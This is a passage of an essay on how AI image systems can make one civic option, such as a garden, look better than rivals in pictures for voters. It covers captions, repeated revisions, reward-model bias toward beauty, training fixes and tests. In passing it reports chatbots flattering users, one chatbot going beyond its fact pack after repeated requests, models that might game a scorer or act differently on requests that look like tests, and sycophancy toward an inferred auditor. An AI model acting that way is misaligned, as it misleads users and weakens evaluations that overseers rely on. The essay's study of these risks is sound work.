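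*Claude's Constitution* makes a similar distinction for words. Anthropic published the document, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, in January 2026 to describe how it wants its Claude models to behave, and uses it in training them. Sincere assertions are those Claude puts forward as true, and performative assertions are those both sides know are not Claude's own view. Writing a persuasive essay at a user's request is performative, so it isn't lying. By the same reasoning, an official picture of the garden is close to a sincere assertion about what the town would get, and a campaign picture is closer to the essay.

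However, the person who requests a persuasive essay knows that it is one-sided, whereas a household that receives a picture through the letterbox may not. An advocate's picture should therefore have a caption that names the group behind it and states the conditions it shows, such as "June, twenty years after planting", so that readers can better judge it for themselves.

Advocates will also want pictures of the options they oppose. The garden's supporters might ask for a picture of the market empty on a wet Tuesday. That picture is accurate, and voters should probably see it. But if the group prints it beside the garden in June under the heading "Compare for yourself", the comparison is misleading even though both pictures are accurate. The AI should point this out and offer to draw both places on the same wet Tuesday. If the group refuses, the AI could still supply the separate pictures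 with captions, but it shouldn't help design a page that presents them as a fair comparison.

### When the role is unclear

Often a user will ask only for "a nice picture of the garden option". The AI could ask whether the picture is for an official comparison or for a campaign, which takes a few seconds to answer. Askell and colleagues want Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but they also say that needless questions make a model annoying.

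If nobody is available to answer, the AI can make and label two pictures, one of an ordinary day and one of a fine day. The new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives similar advice for ambiguous requests. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises that advice as covering the plausible interpretations where possible and asking for clarification where necessary.

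An AI usually can't verify what a user says about their role. A council official who wants a flattering picture of a garden could claim to be a campaigner. Captions that list the picture's settings help here too, because they stay with the picture if it ends up in a leaflet it wasn't made for, unless someone crops them off.

### When only one option gets a picture

If a developer asks for pictures of a proposal alone, the AI needn't refuse, but it should offer to draw the present site by the same method and from the same spot. That offer is enough if the person asking is an advocate, but if they are convening the decision, the AI should also explain that showing a picture of only one option may give that option an advantage over those that voters only read about.

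If the convenor still wants only a picture of the garden, the AI should show it in ordinary conditions and put the facts about the other options beside the picture. It should not make the picture deliberately dull, because voters would learn less about the garden and the other options would still have no pictures.

### When a user keeps asking for improvements

Suppose an official is happy with the first picture of the market but sends back the picture of the garden ten times, asking for warmer light, then a few more people, then nicer benches, then more trees. Each change is small, and an AI that considers only the latest request may agree to all of them.

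If the appeal of the garden pictures varies at random along a bell curve, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations more appealing than a typical one. (A standard deviation measures how much the pictures usually differ from the average.) The market gets no such advantage from a single attempt.

An AI working for a convenor should decline to add extra trees, which would contradict the proposal, unless the council publicly changes the plan. Warmer light is a shared setting, so the AI should use it in all three pictures or none. It should add more people only if the counts support that. The benches are undecided, so the official may suggest a new design, but the AI should add it to the list of possibilities for the random draw and invite the same number of revisions for the market and the car park. If the AI worked for an advocate, only the extra trees and an implausible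 crowd would be a problem.

After a few rounds of revision, the AI should also show the user the first version beside the latest one and list the changes. People tend to lose track of small changes, and an overly agreeable AI may not mention them. In the Lausanne experiment, eight of the 200 participants said without being asked that the chatbots agreed too readily, flattered them or reassured them too much. Repeated requests can also lead an AI to break a restriction, as happened in one conversation in the experiment when a chatbot went beyond its fact pack, although what it added was correct.

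In an example from Claude's constitution, a user who asks Claude to improve an essay's flow probably doesn't want the content changed. Likewise, an official who asks for a nicer picture of the garden hasn't asked for changes to the garden itself.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules

Neither company wrote its main published principles with this problem in mind. The constitution's sections on honesty and political topics contain no rule about pictures, and neither do the definitions of the Model Spec's five values in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Anyone who wants a model to draw options evenly has to work out what the general principles imply.

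Askell and colleagues say Claude should not create false impressions through "technically true statements, deceptive framing, selective emphasis", and an accurate picture can mislead in the same ways. They allow appeals to emotion only if these are accurate and relevant, so a picture could show shade on a hot day but could not put a golden sunset over just one option. They also suggest that Claude should suspect manipulation if it wouldn't feel comfortable telling people how it was trying to influence them, or if it expects them to be upset if they found out. A council could apply the same test by asking whether it would be comfortable stating in a caption that it chose the picture because it was the prettiest of two hundred.

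The constitution's honesty rules mainly cover what Claude asserts to the people it is talking to, and voters are usually not in the conversation. The official knows how the picture was made, so a rule against deceiving the official doesn't protect the households that receive the leaflet. Askell and colleagues cover such cases under avoiding harm, where they ask Claude not to produce deceptive essays, code or other artefacts. That would presumably include pictures, but Claude has to weigh the harm against the benefits, and making a garden look slightly sunnier than it would be may not seem very harmful.

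The same part of the constitution holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what it is told to do. This matters a great deal for details that a request leaves unspecified. A campaigner who asks for sunshine has made that choice, but if the model adds it without being asked, the model has made the choice and bears most of the responsibility.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Drawing a garden from the words "twenty trees" is one such situation. Newsroom America reports that honesty in the new Spec includes being truthful about what the model does and what it is uncertain about, which would support a caption listing the details the model invented. The Spec also values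 human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

Mowshowitz quotes a passage that warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", as one would if it brightened the garden ten times without comment. The passage also warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants, which rules out quietly adding clouds to a campaigner's picture to give voters balance. Similarly, under the constitution, Claude should say so if it isn't helping fully. Under both documents, an AI that tones down a picture has to tell the user.

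Under the constitution, Claude should be even-handed on political topics by default, but *operators*, the businesses and others who build products on Claude, can change this within limits. A campaign group could therefore set up a tool that argues for the garden. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, which is close to showing each option at its best. They don't explain how to make a single picture of the garden even-handed.

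Mowshowitz sees the Model Spec as rules for action and the constitution as more concerned with character and judgement. An official leaflet probably needs rules more, because residents can check whether three pictures have the same weather but can't check whether a model exercised good judgement. Judgement is more useful for exceptions such as the market's crowd. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases. An official's request for attractive pictures of all three options would be a good difficult case to add.

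Newsroom America reports that a new subsection of the Spec explains how earlier conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. This is normally helpful, but it could bias the pictures. If an official has spent a month using an assistant to write a grant application for the garden, the same assistant might make the garden look slightly better without being asked. The council should make official pictures in a fresh session that contains only the record of facts and the settings.

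The council could also stop individual officials from changing the settings. OpenAI's rules let developers direct an application within the company's limits, and let users direct the model within limits the developer sets. If the council put its shared settings in the developer's instructions, an official who asked for sunshine over the garden would also get sunshine over the market and the car park.

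## Training an image-making AI not to favour an option

A council can specify the same weather, viewpoint and date for all three pictures and still get a leaflet that favours the garden. No list of settings covers everything in a picture, and the image model fills in the rest from what it learned in training. Better training would help with those remaining details, and it would also help the many people who ask for a picture of a garden without specifying any settings.

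### How a taste for beauty gets in

An image model learns what a garden looks like from captioned pictures. Many of those pictures probably come from designers, tourist boards and people who photograph gardens in good weather, while few people photograph a car park to show it off. If so, the model's typical garden will look better than most real gardens, but its typical car park won't be flattered in the same way.

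That is a guess about the data, but a developer could test it. Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues (2025) built a program that searches for requests an image model interprets too narrowly. *MineTheGap* compares the model's pictures with a language model's written variations on the same request. Running it on "a public garden" might show whether the image model ever depicts a garden in winter.

The mood of a generated picture probably depends more on later training than on the original training pictures. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that demographic bias comes mainly from the original pictures, whereas a bias towards beauty comes from tuning on people's ratings. In this tuning, developers ask people which of several pictures is better, train a *reward model* to predict the answers, and use its scores to train the image model.

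The raters' tastes end up in those scores. For *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank faces in sets of four. They told participants that AI had made every face, although half were real photographs. Even among the real photographs, people tended to rank faces higher when they found them more attractive. They did this when asked to judge image quality, and more strongly when asked about aesthetic preference. The researchers also tested five reward models trained on human preferences. In four of them, attractiveness was more closely tied to the score than any of 39 other facial features.

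Optimising images for a reward model's score can override the request. When the researchers used one reward model to improve one image model's pictures of "an unattractive face", the average attractiveness of the faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

It can also change details that the request leaves open. In *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues started with pictures of people of different races for requests such as "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital", then adjusted the pictures to raise their reward-model scores. After this adjustment with two of the models, an automatic classifier labelled as white more than three-quarters of the people who had not originally looked white. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) traced social bias from people's ratings into reward models and video generators.

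None of these experiments involved town squares, and the most dramatic results came from adjusting individual pictures with fairly old image models. But a score that is higher for prettier faces may well be higher for prettier places too, which would favour the garden over the car park.

It would also make drawbacks harder to show. Guo and colleagues wrote requests that deliberately asked for things like poor lighting or negative emotions. The reward model HPSv3 scored a picture that fitted such a request above a more conventional one only 38 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. An older model trained only to match pictures with text got more than 96 per cent right. Google's Nano Banana image generator followed these requests well, so a developer can avoid the problem.

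Tuning on preferences can also make pictures more alike. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much a model varied its pictures when the requests called for variety. After one common kind of tuning, its score for variety of tone fell from 0.408 to 0.168, and its pictures looked much the same even when the requests were for dark or black-and-white ones. A uniform look may help when making matched depictions, but it can still favour one option. If the look is bright and glossy, it probably flatters lawns more than tarmac, and the council can't get a picture of either in the rain.

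### Before the image model starts

Bias can also enter earlier, when a language model rewrites the user's request, as OpenAI's does. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) studied this step by sending 280 everyday requests, such as "a living room", to three commercial systems. They sent each request first with no country named, then with a country named and in a language spoken there. The rewritten requests for the United States stayed closest to those with no country named, while those for non-Western countries gained a narrow set of stereotyped words whatever the topic.

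The researchers then gave the original and rewritten requests to image models that don't rewrite requests, and found that the rewriting caused some of the stereotypes in the pictures. A developer could run the same comparison on the town's options, to see whether rewriting adds words like "lush" and "vibrant" to "garden" but "grey" to "car park".

The instructions for rewriting a request can affect how biased the pictures are. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) found that systems with a language model in front followed requests more closely but also produced more demographic bias, and linked this to the standing instructions that tell the language model how to expand a request. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, Peinl (2025) had a language model rewrite requests to reduce bias, and the pictures became more varied without any change to the image models.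 When the original request was elaborate, though, the result sometimes strayed from what the user wanted.

A language model may also lean towards one of the options. Replacing parking with a garden is a political issue in many towns. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT's answers to users who had revealed nothing about themselves were most like its answers to left-leaning users. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) found that language models tended to make American parties' positions look more polarised than they are. Neither study tested pictures, but a leaning could affect a picture if the language model described the garden as full of families and the car park as full of exhaust fumes.

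Images that tell a story may be more biased. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) tested four recent models from OpenAI and Google and found more social bias in storyboards and comics than in single photographs. A council that asks for a comic strip about a day in the new garden leaves more details up to the model than one that asks for a single picture.

An official can also favour the garden by having its picture redone ten times and the market's only once. Software can do something similar without being asked, because some systems generate several pictures and show only the one with the highest reward score. Training that scores each picture separately can't correct for this. A developer would have to train on whole conversations and score the final pictures of the garden and the market together.

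### What political tests of text can offer

AI companies already test whether their models treat political opponents evenly in writing. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for help on one topic from opposing political positions. Another AI model checked whether the two answers were equally thorough and engaged. The test also measured how often models refused and whether their answers acknowledged opposing views. OpenAI had published its own test a month earlier, with about 500 questions on 100 topics. OpenAI worded each topic in several ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and found that emotionally charged questions were the most likely to produce biased answers.

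The paired design would work for pictures. A tester could ask for one campaign picture of the garden and one of the market, then check whether the model put equal effort into both.

Other parts of these tests don't work for pictures. An essay can include a counterargument or leave out the weather, but a picture of the garden can't easily do either. Two political essays can also disagree completely and still have the same length, structure and quality of evidence. Pictures of a garden and a car park have no such common form, so a grader can't simply ask whether they are equally good.

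### Swapping the sponsor

Recent research on bias in image models is mostly about faces, social groups and style. None of these studies trained a model to draw rival options without favouring one, so the methods in this section are proposals adapted from work with other aims.

The simplest method is to train the model on pairs of requests that differ only in a label that shouldn't affect the picture, such as whether a proposed garden is the mayor's idea or the opposition's. Most image models turn random noise into a picture step by step, so the developer would start both pictures from the same noise. Any difference between them would then come from the label, and training would reduce it.

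Labels in a prompt can affect how an image model depicts people. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) tested two older image models with prompts about ideologies. Up to half of the people in pictures for "communist" and "terrorist" prompts looked overweight, compared with none for "democrat".

The training also needs pairs in which the picture should change, such as a garden with twenty trees and one with five. Otherwise the model could make every pair match by ignoring the request. The two requests in a pair should also come from people in the same role, because a model can reasonably draw a sunnier garden for a campaigner than for a council.

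Swapping the sponsor tests whether the model favours the mayor, but not whether it favours gardens. To test for a bias towards gardens, the developer has to compare pictures of different options, which should differ in content but match in light, sharpness and upkeep.

### Reward minus a weight times the gap

A developer could discourage uneven pictures by training the model to maximise

J = R − λG

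where R is the usual reward for a set of pictures, including how well they follow the proposals, and G is the gap in mood or finish between the options. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the gap counts. In this invented example, the model can draw the garden and the market in three ways.

| Pictures of the garden and the market | R | G | J if λ = 0 | J if λ = 1 | J if λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
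| Sunny garden, cloudy market | 8 | 3 | 8 | 5 | −7 |
| Both in ordinary daylight | 7 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Both in thick fog | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Without a penalty, the sunny garden and cloudy market score highest. With a weight of 1, ordinary daylight scores highest. With a weight of 5, hiding both places in fog does, because two pictures that show nothing can't differ. In this example, any weight between 0.5 and 3 gives the sensible result, but a developer wouldn't know that range in advance and would have to look at the pictures.

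Part of the gap in mood may also be real, because a garden is a more pleasant place to sit than a car park. The developer could allow for this by working out how each option normally scores under the agreed settings. If gardens average 6 for mood and markets average 5, a picture of a garden that scores 7 beside a market that scores 5 is too flattering by one point, not two. The averages should come from measured 3D models or real places, because averages from the image model's own pictures would include the bias that the penalty is meant to remove.

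In the closest existing work, Mannering and colleagues corrected the reward itself, adjusting each score according to how attractive the face was. Their formula penalised both large changes to the original scores and any remaining correlation between attractiveness and the new scores. For one pair of image model and reward model, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09. They did not train an image model with the corrected scores.

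Chen and colleagues tuned an image model on scores corrected for glossiness. They had noticed that adding the word "realistic" to a request lowered the score of an overly glossy picture, so they trained a more general version of this correction, a small shift in the numbers that represent the request. After tuning on the corrected scores, the model's variety of tone was 0.412, about the same as before any tuning.

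*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) describes another correction, which works mainly by changing the text given to the reward model with the picture. For reward models that take only a picture, the method adds a little noise to it and uses the scores of the clean and noisy versions to push training in opposite directions, so that a bias affecting both scores partly cancels out. Chen and colleagues compared their method with the text-based version, which kept more variety of tone than ordinary tuning but less than the untuned model. Either correction might reduce flattery in general, but neither compares options with each other.

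### Ratings from people who disagree

Better initial ratings reduce the need for corrections. The most relevant attempt to collect them is LIVS (Local Intersectional Visual Spaces), a dataset of opinions about AI pictures of public space. Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) spent two years on it with 30 community organisations in Montréal. Residents suggested 634 ideas about what makes a public space inclusive, and the group reduced them to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity.

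Eighteen people then compared pairs of pictures from the image model Stable Diffusion XL. For each pair they saw three of the criteria, picked at random, and moved a slider towards the better picture or left it in the middle. They were told to judge the space and not the people or animals in it. The dataset contains 37,710 comparisons of 13,462 pictures.

The researchers tuned the image model with *direct preference optimisation*, a method that makes the preferred picture in each pair more likely and the other less likely, without a separate reward model. The method needs one winner per pair, so if someone preferred the left picture for safety but the right one for comfort and inclusivity, the right one won two to one, and the training data did not record the conflict.

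This tuning was tested in the workshop where residents declined to pick a winner in just over half of their comparisons. When they did choose, they preferred the tuned model's picture about 700 times and the original model's about 300 times. The tuned model drew clearer walkways and seating but didn't reliably add ramps, tactile paving or signs in several languages. Neutral ratings were most common for inclusivity and diversity, which are hard to see in a picture. *The urban right to AI* treats these ratings as a sign that people need to discuss the question, rather than as something to remove through training.

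Participants also disagreed with each other. Those with mobility difficulties typically gave pictures lower scores for accessibility or safety. Some of them were more likely to prefer the tuned model, although no single characteristic explained participants' choices. With so few participants, these differences are only suggestive.

LIVS wasn't designed to make depictions even, and tuning a model on it could make tilt worse. A model trained to draw comfortable, inviting places may add seating to a market that has none in its plans, and it can make a garden look more improved than a car park. A model developer who wanted even depictions would ask raters whether a picture represents the proposal fairly, rather than whether they would like to go there.

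The raters should include supporters of each option, and the developer shouldn't just average their scores. Suppose 80 raters support the garden and 20 support the car park. The garden's supporters give a sunny picture of the garden 9 out of 10 for fairness and the car park's supporters give it 2, for an average of 7.6. A plainer picture gets 7 from the garden's supporters and 6 from the car park's, for an average of 6.8. Training on the average would reward the sunny picture, whereas training on the lower of the two groups' scores would reward the plainer one, which both sides can accept.

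This gives each side a veto, and some people would use it to mark down every good picture of a rival option. Asking raters narrow questions would make that harder. A tree specialist can check the answer to "Would the trees be this tall after five years?", for example, so the developer could drop raters who keep getting such questions wrong in their own side's favour.

### Measured shapes and written rules

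Some features of a picture can be checked without ratings. A *depth map* is an image that records how far each point in a scene is from the camera. Software can produce one from a 3D model of the square, and some image models accept it as a guide, so that the stalls and trees come out at the right size. During training, another program could estimate the depths in the finished picture, and the developer could lower the reward when they differ from the map. This would stop the model from making the lawn wider than it is in the 3D model, but not from making the grass greener, because a depth map doesn't record colour.

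A developer could write rules for light, upkeep and crowds, and have a second AI model check each set of pictures against them. "All options have the same weather" and "No picture shows more people than the counts support" are specific enough to check. Anthropic said it did something similar in its 2025 work on political text, rewarding Claude for answers closer to a written set of traits. Residents could read the rules and object to them, which they can't do with a reward model's internal numbers. But the checking model may share the image model's blind spots, particularly if the same company trained both on the same kinds of pictures.

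### How the training could fail

Training for evenness could produce bland pictures that hide real differences. A project in Dortmund, Germany, produced such pictures without aiming for evenness. Before the city's 2025 elections, Fischer, Abdelrahim and Poitz used AI to illustrate the programmes of eight parties (*Benefits and Limitations of Using GenAI for Political Education and Municipal Elections*, 2025). For each party, a language model picked five visible changes that the party's programme would bring to the city, and an image model drew them.

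The pictures for the three large parties the researchers discuss looked much alike, with bright daylight, similar viewpoints and plenty of greenery. Solar panels were on the Greens' list but not in their pictures. A voter could have concluded that the parties wanted the same city. Some of the similarity may have come from the programmes themselves, since local programmes often overlap. But the system also processed each party separately, with no step to identify differences between them. A related project used ChatGPT to illustrate programmes for Germany's national election, and those pictures differed a lot between parties. Fischer and colleagues couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had captured the programmes better or exaggerated the parties' reputations.

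A developer can guard against bland pictures by checking whether people can still tell from them what each proposal contains. If a proposal includes solar panels and people can't find them in its picture, the model should lose reward, even if the set of pictures looks balanced.

The model might also learn to favour an option in ways the scorer doesn't measure. If the penalty covers the sky and the number of people, the trained model could still give the garden warmer reflections in the shop windows or better-dressed visitors. Developers would need to change the scorer from time to time and keep some checks out of training so that the model can't adapt to them.

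The scorer may be measuring something else. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) examined a scorer that seemed to score darker skin higher in tests on synthetic faces. The pattern disappeared on real faces, and the scorer turned out to mark down almost any change to the original pixels. If a council photographed its car park and used inpainting to turn the photograph into a picture of the garden, a scorer like that might give the garden a lower mark because software had altered the photograph. A penalty based on this false gap would train the model to make gardens prettier.

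False balance is harder to prevent. Suppose the town added a fourth option, a windowless warehouse covering the whole square. A model trained with a heavy penalty for differences in mood between pictures might draw the warehouse at sunset and the garden in drizzle, so that both looked equally pleasant. The pictures would pass the test for evenness but mislead viewers about how pleasant each option would be.

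A developer could give the model the original proposals for gardens, markets and warehouses that have since been built, then reward it for producing images that match photographs taken there at random times over a year. This would reward the model for showing an ugly warehouse as ugly. An automatic camera would need to take the photographs, because a person would be tempted to wait for sunny weather.

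## Measuring whether a set of depictions is tilted

A council about to post a leaflet with AI-generated pictures of its options can check in three ways whether the pictures favour one of them. It can inspect the pictures, change words in the prompt that shouldn't matter and see whether the pictures change, or run an experiment in which some randomly chosen people see the pictures and others see only words. Inspection costs almost nothing and the experiment can cost thousands of dollars, but only the experiment measures how the pictures affect people's choices.

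### Inspecting the pictures

Some features should be the same in every picture, while others should match the facts about each option. The garden should look greener than the car park, for example, so requiring equal greenery in all three pictures would make them less accurate.

| Feature | Who or what checks it | What it should match |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of the sky | Software that averages the pixels | The other pictures |
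| Viewpoint and eye height | Anyone with the camera settings from the 3D model | The other pictures |
| Greenery | Software that measures the area of leaves and grass | What the proposal includes |
| Number of people | An AI model, with a person checking its count | Visitor counts for that option |
| Mood of the people | A panel with supporters of every option | The other pictures |
| Missing costs and losses | The same panel | The agreed record of facts |

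A *vision-language model*, an AI model that can answer questions about pictures, could do some of this work. Mushkani (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?*, compared seven such models with 12 Montréal residents on 100 street scenes, half of them photographs and half AI-generated. The models' answers were closest to the residents' on visible features such as plants and the presence of people. They were much further apart on the overall impression a street gave, and hardly matched at all on public amenities. Even on the easiest features, the average agreement score was below 0.5, where 1 would be full agreement. Newer models may do better, but a person should still check the counts.

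Asking an AI model which picture is more appealing is riskier, because its answer may depend on the superficial features the council is trying to detect. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, had eight models score how well pictures matched the requests behind them. The researchers then brightened the pictures, added black borders or wrote words on them. These changes didn't improve the match, but they often raised the scores. For one model, brightening raised the average score of indoor scenes, people, animals and illustrations by 5.9 per cent. Telling the model to ignore superficial changes didn't help, as the score still rose by 6.2 per cent. The score for outdoor scenes, which are more like a town square, rose by only 1.7 per cent.

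*Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) found much larger effects when nine newer models chose between pictures of houses, hotels, products or job candidates. The researchers had an image editor make each picture more appealing while keeping its main subject the same. A single edit raised a picture's chance of being chosen by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, and further rounds of editing often raised it more. For houses, the successful edits included twilight, lusher landscaping and less clutter.

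The edits also influenced people. In experiments with 154 participants, people chose the original pictures about 30 per cent of the time and the final versions 62 to 68 per cent of the time. An AI judge may therefore help predict which picture of the garden will make it look most appealing, but the judge isn't neutral. When an image model evened out the irrelevant features before the judge compared two pictures, the edited pictures' advantage shrank but didn't disappear. Cherep and colleagues also acknowledge that presentation and substance can be hard to separate. Lusher landscaping is presentation when someone is choosing a house, but in a vote about a garden it is much of what people are voting on.

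AI judges can also raise false alarms. *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?* (Park and Kim, 2025) found that vision-language models rated more pictures as persuasive than human raters did. AI judges can also show position bias, which is a tendency to favour a picture because of its place in the order. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) notes that researchers have done little work on the biases of AI judges that handle pictures. A council that uses an AI judge should at least have it compare each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and discard any answer that changes.

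A panel can look for things the list leaves out. The council could show the panel the leaflet and ask which option they think its maker wants to win. If most panelists name the garden, including those who support it, the council should probably review the pictures. But people might also guess the garden because councils tend to like gardens, so a second panel should answer the same question after reading only the text.

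The council should publish the panel's disagreements along with its verdict. If half the panel thinks the people in the garden look unnaturally happy and the other half doesn't, an average score would hide the dispute. Mushkani (2026), in *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated*, recommends reporting disagreements in tests of AI judgements about streets, as well as how often people say that a question doesn't apply.

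### Swapping words that shouldn't matter

A *swap test* checks the image system rather than the finished leaflet. The tester sends the same request many times, changing only one detail, such as whether the garden is the mayor's idea or the opposition's, whether the market is called option A or option C, or which option is listed first.

A tester needs more than one picture of each kind, because an image model draws a different garden every time. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* notes that changing a word in a request also changes the composition, lighting and poses. The tester therefore has to measure how much the pictures vary by chance.

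In a hypothetical test, a model draws 100 gardens for the mayor and 100 for the opposition. The mayor's gardens contain 31 people on average and the opposition's 26. The tester then splits all 200 pictures at random into two groups of 100, and repeats this 1,000 times. If the groups differ by five or more people on average in only 12 of those splits, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the developer should find out why the mayor's gardens contain more people. The 200 pictures would cost about five dollars.

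Research on text shows that a label describing who is asking can greatly change a language model's answers. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six language models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ. When the models had no information about the asker, their answers were closer to Democrats' answers on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, this fell to between 14 and 43 per cent. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat made much less difference. Naming a think tank instead had a similar but smaller effect.

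The unlabelled question wasn't neutral either. When Törnberg and Schimmel had the models describe the likely asker, 94 per cent of the answers mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. A request for a picture of the garden that names no sponsor may likewise be a poor baseline, so the tester should compare the mayor's gardens directly with the opposition's. The tester should also copy the wording of real requests from council staff, in case a model responds differently to requests that look like tests.

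A system that passes may still flatter gardens no matter who proposes them.

### The shift and the gap

The council could test whether the pictures change support by recruiting people in similar towns, so that the test doesn't influence its own voters. It would randomly give some people the agreed facts in words, and the others the same words with the pictures. Everyone would then say whether they support each option. People can support more than one, so the percentages may add up to more than 100.

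An option's *shift* is its support with depictions minus its text baseline. The *gap* between two options is the difference between their shifts. These invented results include those for a second picture of the market, which the council showed to a separate random group.

| Option | Words only | With picture | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market, sunny and busy | 48% | 55% | +7 |
| Garden | 46% | 47% | +1 |
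| Market, in rain with fewer people | 48% | 50% | +2 |

The gap between the sunny market and the garden is 6 points (7 − 1), but the council can't tell from this number whether the pictures are unfair. Most people already know what a lawn with benches looks like, but they may have trouble imagining thirty stalls in a square of that size. If so, they learned more from the picture of the market than from the picture of the garden, and some of the gap reflects that learning rather than unfairness. A dull paragraph about the market would also lower its baseline, which would make its shift look larger.

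Redrawing the market helps because the proposal and the text stay the same. Support was 55 per cent with one faithful picture and 50 per cent with the other, so the 5-point difference comes from details that the proposal doesn't specify. With the rainy picture, the gap between the market and the garden would be only 1 point.

The sunny picture may still be a better guide to what the town would get if most market days are dry and busy. The rain may also have reminded people that the stalls have no roof, a fact that belongs in the text. Because the second picture changed both the weather and the crowd, the council doesn't know which mattered. It could find out by dividing the same number of people among four pictures (sunny and busy, sunny and quiet, rainy and busy, rainy and quiet). It should redraw the garden too, since a 1-point shift from one picture doesn't show that another picture would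 do the same.

A council should aim for support to change little when it swaps one reasonable picture of an option for another, rather than adjust its pictures until the gap between the two shifts is zero. If people misunderstand the market when they only read about it, closing the gap would mean making the market's picture less informative or the garden's more flattering.

### How many people a test needs

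Small effects take a lot of people to detect. Researchers often plan for 80 per cent *power*, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. They usually also accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 15.7 × (s ÷ d)²

where d is the difference to be detected and s is the standard deviation of people's answers. Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of people.

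Individual ratings in Dubey and colleagues' car-free streets experiment had a standard deviation of about 3.1 on the ten-point scale. With that much variation, detecting the 1.0-point advantage of AI pictures over words takes about 150 people in each group (15.7 × 3.1² ÷ 1.0²), and detecting their 0.4-point advantage over cartoons takes about 910. The experiment had about 490 in each group, which gives only a 54 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.4 points.

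Yes-or-no answers need even larger groups. When support is close to half, s is about 0.5, and the numbers come out as follows.

| Difference in support | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 7 points (the sunny market's shift) | About 800 |
| 5 points (the two pictures of the market) | About 1,560 |
| 2 points | About 9,800 |

The 6-point gap would take about 2,200 people in each group, because it combines the uncertainty in four separate percentages. (This assumes that supporting the market tells you nothing about whether someone supports the garden.)

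Dubey and colleagues paid participants 50 cents for about two minutes. At that rate, comparing the two pictures of the market would cost around $1,600 before the recruitment website's fees. Looking for a 2-point difference would take about 19,600 people, in a town with 8,000 households, and cost nearly $10,000. Yet 2 points would be enough to reverse a vote that would otherwise split 49 to 51.

A town council or a competition jury has too few members for any test of this kind, so it also has to rely on outsiders. The effect on its decision could still be large, though nobody could detect it from a single vote. Suppose seven council members decide independently, and each is equally likely to vote for or against a plan. If an attractive picture raises each member's chance of voting yes from 50 to 55 per cent, the plan's chance of passing rises from 50 to 61 per cent.

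A small test is also easy to pass, so if the council shows two pictures to fifty people each and finds no significant difference, it has learned very little. Before testing, it should announce the largest difference it would tolerate, say 3 points, and pass the pictures only if the range of likely values for the difference falls entirely within that limit. Even if there were no real difference, the test would need about 4,800 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of passing the pictures. Few towns would pay for that, but several could share the cost of testing common choices, such as whether to show sun or cloud, or saplings or mature trees.

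### Replacing people with simulated voters

Asking a language model to play thousands of voters would be much cheaper than surveying real ones. The best evidence that this could work comes from Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*. They had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 survey experiments that had involved 119,330 Americans. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. This held even for studies published after the model's training data ended.

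However, Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology writes that the model's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, and that the experiments used text. If a council planned its test using a simulation that predicted a difference of 0.8 points between two pictures when the true difference was 0.4, it would recruit about 230 people for each group instead of 910. Its chance of detecting the difference would then fall from 80 per cent to about 29 per cent.

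A model can also get an average right for the wrong reasons. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with 843 Americans who had said whether they would support affordable housing two miles from their home and an eighth of a mile away. When the housing was closer, homeowners' support fell 0.285 points more than renters' on a four-point scale. Only one model, with a difference of 0.242, met the researchers' standard for a match.

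The match did not hold in the more detailed results. That model understated the difference between owners and renters among Republicans and exaggerated it among independents. Within a typical group, its answers varied only about a tenth as much as people's did. Reversing the order of the questions changed its result by 0.367 points, more than the effect it was supposed to measure. These were fairly small models that anyone can download, and leading models may do better. But a council needs to know whether a picture affects drivers and non-drivers differently, and a simulation that gets the average right may still get this wrong.

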